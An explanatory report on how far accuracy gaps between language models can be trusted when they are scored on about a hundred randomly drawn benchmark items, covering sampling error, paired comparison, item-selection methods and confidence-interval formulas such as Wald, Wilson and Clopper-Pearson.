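# Comparing language models on a hundred randomly drawn test questions: how far the accuracy gap can be trusted

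## What a score on a hundred random questions measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, with a rule for judging whether each response is correct. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each question or task is called an item. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice items from 14 fields of knowledge, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice items in biology, chemistry and physics. In SWE-bench Verified, each item is a fault in a real software project that the model has to fix. A model's accuracy is the percentage of items it gets right, and the accuracy gap between two models is the difference between their percentages.

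Evaluators often score a language model on only a small part of a benchmark. They draw items at random without repeats, commonly about a hundred, and use the score on that draw to represent the score on the full benchmark. How far an accuracy gap between models can be trusted depends on how much each score varies from draw to draw and on what the score is meant to represent.

### Why evaluators score a draw

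Testing a model on a sample of questions saves money and time, and testing has required more of both since models began to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a November 2026 page from a company that tests models independently, reports that testing this Anthropic model costs an average of $26.54 and takes an average of 44.1 minutes per task, while the median time for comparable models is 12.9 minutes. At those averages, a hundred tasks cost $2,654 and take about three days if they run one after another. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that running one OpenAI model through an earlier edition of the same nine-benchmark test suite cost $3,013.30.

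Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each step needs at least one call to the model, and a task can take dozens of steps, so an agent task costs far more than an ordinary question. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and a team still developing an agent may want dozens of passes. The 21,730 agent runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking, cost about $40,000 and covered each combination of nine models and nine benchmarks only once. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that covering each combination eight times, enough to see how much the results vary between runs, would cost roughly $320,000.

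Time can limit the number of test questions even when the models are small and free to run. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) used local hardware and estimated that running every benchmark item for every combination of model and hardware limit would take about 200 days. The study kept all 164 items of one coding benchmark but drew 200 of the 1,319 items in a set of school mathematics problems and 280 of the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, which cut the time to about a week.

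Samples of this size are common. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) scores models on a set of 350 MMLU-Pro questions fixed before any model ran. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares recent models at several settings of reasoning effort, and its budget allowed only 44 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

### How far chance moves the score

Suppose that, if tested on all of MMLU-Pro, a model would answer 70% of the questions correctly, or 8,422 of 12,032. Scoring it on a hundred randomly drawn questions is then like counting heads in a hundred tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The expected score is 70, but only about 9 draws in 100 would give exactly 70.

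We can calculate how far the count strays by scoring each item 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average is 0.7, so a right answer lies 0.3 above it and a wrong one 0.7 below. The average squared distance, called the variance, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Variances of independent items add up, so the count over a hundred items has a variance of 21. Its square root, √21 ≈ 4.6 correct answers, is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. Each item is worth one percentage point, so the standard error is 4.6 points.

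Counts from many tosses form a bell curve around the expected value, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it, or nine points here. A model that scores 70% on the full benchmark can therefore score 61 on one draw and 79 on another through ordinary chance. About 4 draws in 100 fall outside that range.

An evaluator knows the score but not the true accuracy, which is 70% in this example. If the score falls within nine points of the true accuracy on about 95 draws in 100, then an interval extending nine points to either side of the score contains the true accuracy on those same draws. This is a 95% confidence interval. The 95% describes how often the method works over many draws. Any one interval either contains the true accuracy or misses it, and the evaluator can't tell which from the hundred answers. In practice the evaluator also has to estimate the interval's width from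 the score, and formulas differ in how well they do that with so few questions.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. Going from 100 questions to 400 would reduce it from 4.6 points to 2.3. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) presents a mathematics benchmark built from 100 question templates with 20 variants of each. One model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving that would take roughly 400 templates. The 2.29 is lower than the coin's 4.6 partly because an average over 20 variants is steadier than a single answer, but adding variants soon stops helping much. Going from 10 to 20 reduced the standard error by only 3%. Ten templates were still enough to reproduce the ranking of the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. However, a rank correlation covers all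 the models at once, and strong models are easy to tell from weak ones. It is harder to tell apart two models that are next to each other in the ranking.

*Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much scores vary between random draws by taking ten random subsets at each of several sizes from a water engineering benchmark. When a subset contained at least 30% of the benchmark, the error bars on a model's accuracy spanned no more than 5%. Scores on smaller subsets were visibly more spread out.

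Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, measured the same thing on 70 benchmarks. When they kept a random 10% of the items, the average error against the full benchmark was 3.17 points on text benchmarks and 5.48 on agent benchmarks. With 2% of the items, it was 7.37 and 13.32. Agent benchmarks tend to be small, so the same percentage leaves fewer items, which probably explains much of their larger error. Most draws had a smaller error than the average, and a few had a much larger one. Ling and colleagues attribute those bad draws to the tendency of models with similar designs and overlapping training data to fail on the same items, so that a draw with too many easy items raises all their scores together. Testing more models does not average out this error, but it affects the gap between two models less than it affects a single score, provided that both models answer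 the same draw.

For a model with 70% accuracy, a score on 100 random questions misses the true accuracy by about 3.7 points on average. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* justifies its random subsets by citing an earlier result that used 100 questions to estimate accuracy on some 14,000, with an error of about 2%. That result doesn't support random subsets, because its 100 questions were not drawn at random. As Hugging Face notes, the method behind it, tinyBenchmarks, relied on item response theory, a statistical model of how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

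### The full benchmark, or all questions of its kind

In the coin calculation, 70% meant accuracy on the full benchmark. Many people who read a score want to know how well the model handles questions of that kind in general, including those that no benchmark contains. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works with generalized accuracy and assumes that the benchmark's questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population".

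The choice changes the size of the error. If benchmark accuracy is the target, the draw covers part of a finite whole, and the error disappears once the draw covers all of it. In the formula that Ling and colleagues use, the coin's standard error shrinks by a factor of √((N − k)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of items in the full benchmark and k the number in the draw. If generalized accuracy is the target, this discount does not apply, because the full benchmark is only a sample too. For a model with 70% accuracy that answers each item once, and would always answer it the same way, the standard errors in percentage points are:

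| Items scored | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| All 12,032 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100 of GPQA Diamond's 198 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| All 198 | 0 | 3.3 |

When a hundred questions are drawn from twelve thousand, the standard error is nearly the same whether the score estimates accuracy on the full benchmark or on the wider range of questions it represents. The difference is large for GPQA Diamond, where an evaluator who runs all 198 questions has no sampling error for the benchmark itself but still has a standard error of 3.3 points for the wider range. Even a complete run has some run-to-run noise, because models can answer the same question differently each time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* finds that evaluations often ignore this variation.

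Two models can therefore differ reliably on a benchmark while it remains unclear which is better on similar questions in general. NIST found such pairs among 22 models on GPQA Diamond. Their difference in benchmark accuracy was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would plausibly produce, but their difference in generalized accuracy was not. This is common because many current benchmarks have no more than a hundred tasks. The suite described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes one benchmark of 100 tasks, others of 66 and 70, and a subset of 40. Running every task in a benchmark settles a model's score on it, but as evidence about similar tasks elsewhere, that score is about as informative as one from a random draw of the same size.

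Related questions add a further complication. MMLU, the older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, covers many academic and professional subjects, and a model that does well in mathematics will probably do well in physics, so its results on different questions are not quite independent. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) shows that this dependence cancels out when the sample is used to estimate the score on the full benchmark. The model's strengths raise its expected average on both alike, and the error is only the difference between the two averages. When the question is how reliable the benchmark score itself is, the dependence does not cancel, and the evaluator has to estimate how much the model's ability varies between subjects and widen the interval to match.

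Checking a published figure requires benchmark accuracy, but choosing a model for a job requires at least generalized accuracy, whose estimate rests on a less secure assumption. Estimating benchmark accuracy assumes that the hundred questions were drawn at random from the benchmark, and the evaluator makes this true by drawing them that way. Estimating generalized accuracy also treats the benchmark's own questions as a random sample from a larger super-population. People wrote GPQA's questions and decided which to keep, rather than drawing them at random from all possible science questions, so the super-population is hypothetical. Assuming one is reasonable for some benchmarks and doubtful for others.

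### Model A and model B

In an invented example, an evaluator draws 100 items at random from a much larger benchmark and runs models A and B on all of them. A gets 71 right and B gets 62, a gap of nine points. Chance alone can move a single model's score by that much.

The remaining items are not all wrong answers. A answers 27 items wrongly and refuses 2, where a refusal is a response in which the model, or a safety filter in front of it, declines the item. B answers 28 wrongly and refuses 6, and it also has 4 failed runs, which are items with no recorded response because of an error, a timeout or a crash. Item by item, the two models' results line up as follows:

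| | B right | B wrong | B refuses | B's run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 55 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 71 |
| A wrong | 7 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| A refuses | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 28 | 6 | 4 | 100 |

Both models are right on 55 items, only A on 16, only B on 7, and neither on 22. The 55 and the 22 affect both scores equally, so the 9-point gap comes entirely from the other 23 items (16 minus 7). Paired comparison, which analyses two models item by item, relies on this fact.

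B gave no answer on ten items and A on two. B's non-answers include 7 of the 16 items that only A got right, with four refusals and three failed runs. A refused both of the items it didn't answer, and B got both wrong.

The scores of 71 and 62 count all twelve of these non-answers as wrong, and the denominator, the number of items the count of correct answers is divided by, is 100 for both models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* does the same with real results, counting a refusal on GPQA as an incorrect attempt and a Terminal-Bench trial that ends without a verdict as a failure. Other rules are possible, and some of them change the gap, but this report counts every non-answer as wrong until it discusses refusals and failed runs separately.

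## Drawing the questions

Models A and B answered the same hundred items, drawn at random from the full benchmark. An evaluator can meet both conditions with a few lines of code if the steps come in the right order.

### The procedure

1. List every eligible item, with its identifier and the version of the benchmark. One name can cover several sets: Ling and colleagues count 546 items in GPQA, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, count 448, and the Diamond subset has 198. Exclusions belong in this step too, for example items with pictures that one of the models cannot read.
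2. Draw a hundred items at random, without repeats, and record the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random sequence.
3. Save the identifiers of the drawn items. The seed alone is a weak record, because a re-sorted file or a newer version of the software can turn the same seed into a different draw.
4. Run every model on the saved list, with the same prompts and the same scoring rules.
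5. Keep the list, whatever the scores turn out to be.

If an evaluator skips the fourth step and draws a separate hundred questions for each model, part of the nine-point gap could come from the questions, since B's hundred might contain more hard ones than A's. The evaluator also couldn't make the item-by-item table for A and B, because the two models would have almost no questions in common.

The first hundred rows of a benchmark file can be a biased sample, because these files often group questions by subject. On the water engineering benchmark in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, ten commercial models averaged 83% on power system questions and 70% on questions about industry standards. If the file began with power systems, the first hundred rows could put a typical model 13 points higher than if it began with industry standards, and a confidence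 interval would not account for the difference. Picking the hundred tasks that run fastest or cost least also biases the sample, because long tasks tend to be hard.

Redrawing the questions after seeing the scores biases the results in a subtler way. If models A and B are equally accurate, A leads on half of all draws, ignoring ties, so an evaluator who wants A to win and allows up to three draws will get that result about seven times in eight. Redrawing can also inflate a single model's score. A model with a true accuracy of 70% scores about 75%, on average, on the best of five draws. Even an honest evaluator can bias the results by drawing again whenever a score looks odd but never when it looks right. If a hundred questions are too few, the evaluator can draw more from those not yet used, run every model on them and report results for the enlarged set, ideally with its size fixed before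 the first scores came in.

### When the draw is a large part of the benchmark

A score on questions drawn without repeats varies less than the coin calculation suggests. Its standard error is the one from the coin calculation multiplied by the finite-population factor, √((N − k)/(N − 1)), where N is again the number of questions in the full benchmark and k the number drawn.

The factor follows from one fact: all N items together always give the same total, so the total has no variance. Let σ² be the variance of one item's result, which is 0.21 for a model with 70% accuracy. Without repeats, each right answer in the draw leaves slightly fewer right answers to be had, so the results of any two drawn items lean in opposite directions. Their covariance, the measure of how far two quantities move together, must be −σ²/(N − 1) for the variance of the full total to come out at zero. A draw of k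 items contains k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its count of right answers is

kσ² − k(k − 1)σ²/(N − 1) = kσ² × (N − k)/(N − 1).

The standard error is the square root of the variance, which gives the factor. For a draw of 100 items and a model with 70% accuracy:

| Full benchmark | N | Factor | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.996 | 4.6 |
| GPQA | 448 | 0.882 | 4.0 |
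| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.705 | 3.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, the finite population correction makes no noticeable difference. On GPQA Diamond, it reduces the standard error by nearly a third, though an evaluator who has already run 100 of the 198 questions might do better to run the other 98 and eliminate the sampling error.

The factor applies only to benchmark accuracy, so an estimate of generalized accuracy should leave it out. Yauney and colleagues separated the two targets by splitting each benchmark in half. They chose small sets of items from one half and used the other half to represent new questions from the same source.

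### Hard draws and easy draws

A draw with too many hard items lowers most models' scores together, and Ling and colleagues call this movement the common shift. They define an item's ease as the share of models that get it right. The shift is the average ease of the drawn items minus the average ease of all items, which is the same number as the average error of the models' scores. Its typical size is

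s = c(k) × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), where c(k) = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))).

Here M is the number of models, c(k) combines the finite-population factor with the usual 1/√k, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results across items. ρ is 0 if one model's success on an item doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same items. The formula simplifies by treating σ as equal for all models and ρ as equal for all pairs.

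A and B show what a plausible ρ looks like. If their results were unrelated, they would both be right on about 44 of the 100 items (0.71 × 0.62). They are both right on 55, which works out to a correlation of 0.50. On a very large benchmark, c(k) × σ is the coin's 4.6 points, and the shift has these typical sizes:

| Number of models | Shift if ρ = 0 | Shift if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
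| 2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.2 |

If the models' results were uncorrelated, good and bad luck would cancel out, and the shift would approach zero as the evaluator added models. When the results are correlated, adding models shrinks the second term under the root but not ρ. An evaluator who tests a hundred models on one draw therefore learns hardly more about whether the draw was hard than one who tests ten.

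The size of the shift also explains why bad draws are rare but severe. The models' average error is at least as large as the shift, so the bell curve for the shift gives a minimum probability of a large average error. With ρ = 0.5 and a hundred models, the average error exceeds five points on at least one draw in eight. The most common average error is about 2.7 points, but occasional bad draws raise the mean to 3.7. An evaluator cannot tell from the scores on a single draw whether it is a bad one.

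Drawing separate questions for A and B would shift each model's accuracy independently. With ρ = 0.5, the two shifts would typically differ by 4.6 points (3.2 × √2), about half of the gap between the models. When both models answer the same questions, most of the shift cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other.

### Picking the best of many random draws

The remedy that Ling and colleagues propose, BestRand, draws many candidate sets and keeps the most typical one. It uses a few probe models, which are models run only to judge the candidates and which take no part in the comparison. For a draw of 100 items, at the default settings, it has four steps:

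1. Draw a pool of 400 items at random and run five probe models on all of them.
2. Compute each probe's average score on the pool. These five averages are the reference.
3. Draw 128 candidate sets of 100 items from the pool, and compute each probe's average on each set from the stored results. For every set, add up the squared differences between the five averages and the reference.
4. Keep the set with the smallest sum, and run the models under comparison on it.

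BestRand redraws the list 127 times without breaking the rule against redrawing, because it chooses the final list before any of the compared models has run. It works to the extent that items that are hard for the probes are also hard for other models. If the probes' results explain a share R² of the variation in item ease, perfect matching would shrink the shift from s to s√(1 − R²). Probes that explain three quarters of the variation could therefore at best halve the shift.

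Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 44 text, 16 multimodal (mixing text and images) and 10 agent benchmarks. They drew 10,000 sets for each setting and measured how far the models' scores on a set lay from their scores on the full benchmark. The average errors, in points, were:

| Share of items kept | Text: random | Text: BestRand | Multimodal: random | Multimodal: BestRand | Agent: random | Agent: BestRand |
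|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 6.27 | 6.89 | 6.16 | 13.32 | 11.94 |
| 5% | 4.60 | 3.92 | 4.30 | 3.83 | 8.22 | 7.30 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 2.67 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 5.48 | 4.82 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 1.73 | 1.96 | 1.71 | 3.65 | 3.14 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.82 | 1.56 |

Two percent of MMLU-Pro is 241 items, while 2% of Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, is two.

BestRand did best in every comparison, though usually by half a point or less once the draw included a tenth of the items. Its advantage was larger in avoiding bad draws. Ling and colleagues counted how often each method's error exceeded the average error of a random draw, and how often it fell in the range of the worst 30% of random draws. BestRand had about half the risk of its three strongest competitors, including plain random drawing. It also stayed ahead when the probes were older than the tested models, weaker than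 them or from different families.

BestRand needs 2,000 answers from its probes, five probes on 400 items each. On the text benchmarks, its average error was about 16% below that of a random draw. An evaluator can get the same reduction by randomly drawing roughly 140 items instead of 100, which takes 80 more answers for two models. If every answer costs the same, BestRand becomes cheaper than drawing more items at around fifty models, or at fewer if the probes are cheap to run or their results already exist. It offers little for a comparison of A with B, since it mainly reduces the shift, and a shared list already keeps most of the shift out of the gap.

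### Drawing by subject

A stratified draw divides the benchmark into groups, usually subjects, and picks questions at random within each. This prevents a sample of a hundred science questions from having hardly any physics by chance.

The evaluator must decide how many items to draw from each subject. Yauney and colleagues draw the same number from every subject. For a hundred items and MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, that means seven from each, or 98 in all. Equal numbers suit a benchmark whose official score is the plain average of its subject scores. If the official score counts every item equally, they give small subjects too much weight, so the evaluator must either draw items in proportion to each subject's size or weight the subject scores by size afterwards.

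*Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* drew test subsets from 4,000 questions, taking the same percentage from each combination of nine subfields and three question types (concepts, engineering applications, and calculation). Average accuracy hardly depended on subset size, changing by less than 1.9 points for one model and 1.5 for another between 10% and 100% of the questions. Accuracy scattered more widely below 30%, especially on calculation questions, and the study recommends keeping at least 30% of each type within each subfield, or about 1,200 questions in total. A draw of 100 would leave fewer than four questions per combination on average, enough to balance the total but too few to report subfields separately.

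Stratifying by subject usually improves precision a little, because it removes only the part of the variance that comes from differences between subjects. On the water engineering benchmark, the ten commercial models' average accuracy ranged from 70% to 83% across subfields, and differences of that size account for at most 2.4% of the variance in item results. Removing that 2.4% would cut the standard error by about 1%. The gain is larger for a model whose accuracy varies more between subjects. If a model scored 90% in subjects that make up half the items and 50% in the rest, a stratified draw of 100 would lower its standard error from 4.6 points to 4.1. Stratifying is a worthwhile precaution that takes little effort, but it does not replace drawing more items.

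### Choosing items from earlier models' results

Public leaderboards hold results on each question for hundreds of earlier models. Several methods use these records to find a few questions that can represent many others.

Anchor Points (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) relies on a pattern in these records. Across models, confidence in the right answer to one item often rises and falls with confidence in the right answer to another, so running both items is largely redundant. The method computes the correlation for every pair of items, groups the most strongly correlated items and keeps the central item of each group. A new model's score is its average confidence in the right answers to the kept items, weighted by group size.

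The method needs complete results from at least ten earlier models, including the probability each model assigned to the right answer, which companies often do not disclose for closed models. Vivek and colleagues tested sets of 1 to 30 items on six language classification tasks, where the method ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt better than random draws did. They acknowledge that the correlations among earlier models sometimes fail to hold for a new one, and that they have no theory for choosing which earlier models to use.

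Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, instead group items with item response theory. In the form with two parameters for each item, the theory gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Maia Polo and colleagues let ability have several dimensions, so that a model can be strong on one kind of question and weak on another. They estimate the parameters from earlier models' full results, sort the items into a hundred groups with similar parameters, and keep the item nearest the centre of each group. For a new model, they combine a weighted average of its results on the hundred items with the theory's prediction of its results on the remaining items.

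The average error of about two points on MMLU is for the result of this whole calculation, not for the plain percentage of right answers on those hundred items. The standard errors for random draws do not apply to that percentage.

Adaptive methods choose each item based on the model's previous answers, as some computerised school tests do. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every item from the results of 102 earlier models. Their program then keeps a running estimate of the new model's ability and picks the item with the highest Fisher information, which measures how much the answer will sharpen that estimate. Fisher information is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the model's estimated chance of getting it right. The p(1 − p) term is 0.25 for an item with an even chance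 and about 0.05 for one with a 95% chance, so the second gives about a fifth as much information if the two items have the same discrimination.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on successive snapshots of six models in training. On MMLU, the method's scores varied less from snapshot to snapshot than scores on random draws of fifty times as many questions, and they better predicted how models would rank on a related benchmark.

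An adaptive test has a serious drawback for comparing A and B, because each model gets its own items and the evaluator can't compare their answers item by item. It also produces an ability estimate instead of a percentage. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried both an adaptive test and a fixed list shared by all models on six benchmarks of harmful or dangerous requests. Where the adaptive test reached a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark, it used at least 80% fewer items. The fixed lists used 80% to 99.8% fewer.

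Selecting items on which models differ is especially useful for safety benchmarks. On one of the six, 67 of 77 models gave a safe response to more than 95% of the items, so most items in a random draw from it would separate almost no models.

### When chosen items beat random ones

Studies that compare these methods with random draws seem to disagree, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the question set, the number of earlier models, and how closely the new models resemble the earlier ones.

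Choosing items works better than drawing them at random when the set is very small. Yauney and colleagues checked how often a small set puts two models in the same order as the full benchmark. With 300 earlier models to learn from, the selection methods Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks did better than random draws at around ten items, but random draws were competitive by about 250 items. A hundred items lies between these sizes.

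The advantage over random draws mostly disappears when there are few earlier models to learn from. Ling and colleagues gave every method the results of only five earlier models. On text benchmarks with 10% of the items kept, tinyBenchmarks had an average error of 3.26 points and Anchor Points 6.78, against 3.17 for random draws. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 items per new model and full results from at least 63 earlier models for each benchmark. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, nine of the ten more elaborate methods had an average error more than 20% lower than that of a random draw.

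The choice of items contributed little to that success. Zhang and colleagues also drew 50 items at random and used a regression, fitted on the earlier models, to predict the full score from the 50 results. This cut the error by 37%, compared with 30% for tinyBenchmarks' best version. Since error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, raising a random draw from 50 items to 126 would give about the same 37% cut. Searching through 10,000 random sets for the best one increased the cut only to 42%.

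Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, likewise found that adding a regression improved the existing selection methods. They did, however, gain more from selection, using a rule that favors items that are informative about the full score but do not duplicate each other. On benchmarks scored right or wrong, this rule performed best with 30 or 50 earlier models but performed poorly with 15.

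When Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with the weaker models as the earlier ones and the strongest as the new ones, none of the existing methods consistently beat the plain average of a random draw. Bowyer and colleagues explain that a model far stronger than those used to select the questions may get every selected question right, and the regression then pulls its estimate down towards the scores it was fitted to. An evaluator comparing two newly released models is usually in this position, so a random draw is the safer choice.

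Results from earlier models can still help after a random draw. Zhang and colleagues used them to predict the new model's result on every item, drawn and undrawn, then corrected the predictions by their average error on the drawn items, where the true results were known. With this correction, bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The method beat the plain average even for models stronger than the earlier ones, but the gains were modest and shrank the stronger the new models were.

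## The confidence interval around one model's score

Model A got 71 of its 100 questions right. Five common methods estimate the width of the confidence interval from that score alone.

All five formulas assume that the results on different items are independent. The items can differ in difficulty, because every random pick has the same chance of being an item that model A gets right. The formulas also leave out the finite-population correction, so their intervals are too wide when estimating accuracy on a small benchmark.

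### Five ways to compute it

The **textbook interval**, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the score as a fraction and n the number of items. For A, 0.71 × 0.29 / 100 is 0.00206, its square root is 0.0454, and 1.96 times that is 0.089. The interval runs from 62.1% to 79.9%. The formula rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. It also rests on a second approximation, that the standard error at the observed score equals the standard error at the true accuracy.

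The **Wilson interval** keeps the bell curve and drops the second approximation. It contains every possible true accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score, with the standard error computed at p. Solving that condition for p gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

A's interval is centered at 0.7292/1.0384, or 70.2%, with a half-width of 8.8 points, so it runs from 61.5% to 79.0%. If A's true accuracy were 61.5%, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and A's score of 71% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true accuracy. If the true accuracy were 79.0%, the standard error would be 4.1 points, and the score would be 1.96 standard errors below. Because the standard error is larger at the lower end, the interval extends further below the score than above it.

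The **exact interval**, or Clopper-Pearson interval, replaces the bell curve with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of right answers. Its lower end, 61.1%, is the accuracy at which a model would get 71 or more right on 2.5% of draws. Its upper end, 79.6%, is the accuracy at which a model would get 71 or fewer right on 2.5% of draws. The exact method guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every true accuracy, and coverage is usually higher than that because counts are whole numbers.

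A **Bayesian beta interval** starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test. The usual prior treats all accuracies from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Combining it with 71 right and 29 wrong answers gives a beta distribution with parameters 72 and 30 (one more than each count). The interval runs from the 2.5% point of this distribution to its 97.5% point, which is 61.4% to 79.0%. Under this prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, which is how many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval.

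The **bootstrap** replaces formulas with repeated drawing from the results already in hand:

1. Draw 100 results at random from the model's 100 results, allowing repeats, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the score on this new set.
3. Repeat both steps some 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 scores as the ends of the interval.

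For A, this gives about 62% to 80%. The method assumes that the hundred results represent the full benchmark well. It is useful because it works for almost any score, including ones without a simple formula.

The same calculations for B's 62, and for two much higher scores, give these 95% intervals:

| Method | 62 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 52.5–71.5 | 62.1–79.9 | 95.3–100.7 | 100–100 |
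| Wilson | 52.2–70.9 | 61.5–79.0 | 93.0–99.4 | 96.3–100 |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 51.7–71.5 | 61.1–79.6 | 93.0–99.8 | 96.4–100 |
| Bayesian beta | 52.2–70.9 | 61.4–79.0 | 93.0–99.4 | 96.4–99.97 |
| Bootstrap | 52–71 | 62–80 | 95–100 | 100–100 |

For A and B, the choice of method moves each end of the interval by about a point at most, which is small compared with the intervals' width of 17 to 20 points.

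### Where the textbook interval breaks

When a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, the textbook interval extends to 100.7%, which is impossible. The interval also passes 100% at 97 and 99 correct. Cutting it off at 100% doesn't fix the more important error at the lower end, where the textbook interval stops at 95.3% and the Wilson interval at 93.0%.

When a model answers all 100 questions correctly, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the normal-approximation interval has zero width, which would imply that the model never fails. The bootstrap interval also has zero width, because every resample contains only right answers. The exact method gives a lower limit of 96.4%, because a model with accuracy p gets all 100 right with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is 2.5% when p is 96.4%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a model that fails on about one question in 28.

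These cases occur with real models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed intervals for a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions and a mathematics competition of 15 problems, and on both some textbook intervals shrank to nothing and others ran past the possible range. (CLT is the central limit theorem.)

### How often each interval contains the true accuracy

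An interval method's coverage is hard to check on real models because nobody knows their true accuracy, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulated data. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. From each, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, then counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. They ran the experiment five times, with nearly identical results.

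With 100 items, textbook intervals labelled 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated level. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to theirs even on the smallest test sets. Exact intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

The Bayesian method had a built-in advantage because its prior matched the way the simulation chose the accuracies, and a Bayesian interval with the right prior has the right coverage on average. With accuracies drawn from narrower ranges, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, though the excess shrank quickly as items were added. The finding about the textbook interval doesn't depend on this advantage. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, had calculated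 the same averages directly from the binomial distribution and found coverage at 100 items of 92.2% for the textbook interval, 95.1% for Wilson and 96.5% for the exact method.

An average over all accuracies from 0% to 100% is not much use to an evaluator whose model scores 71, however. Adding up the binomial probabilities at particular accuracies shows where the shortfall comes from:

| True accuracy | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
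|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 70% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| 98% | 87% | 95% | 98% |

At 70%, the textbook interval does slightly better than Wilson. Its serious failures occur near 100% and, by symmetry, near 0%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% answers all hundred questions correctly in about 13% of draws, and the textbook interval then has zero width and excludes the true value.

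Small differences between methods in the middle rows mean little, because coverage can change sharply with a tiny change in the true accuracy. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the textbook interval's coverage at 100 items is 95.2% for a true proportion of 0.106 and 91.1% for 0.107. By symmetry, the same holds for accuracies of 89.4% and 89.3%. When a model gets 94 items right, which happens in about 4% of draws at these accuracies, the lower end of its textbook interval is 89.35%, so the interval contains 89.4% but not 89.3%. Brown and colleagues also show that textbook safeguards, such as requiring at least five or ten expected successes and failures, don't prevent poor coverage. With 40 items and a true accuracy of 50%, 20 of each are expected, yet coverage is only 91.9%.

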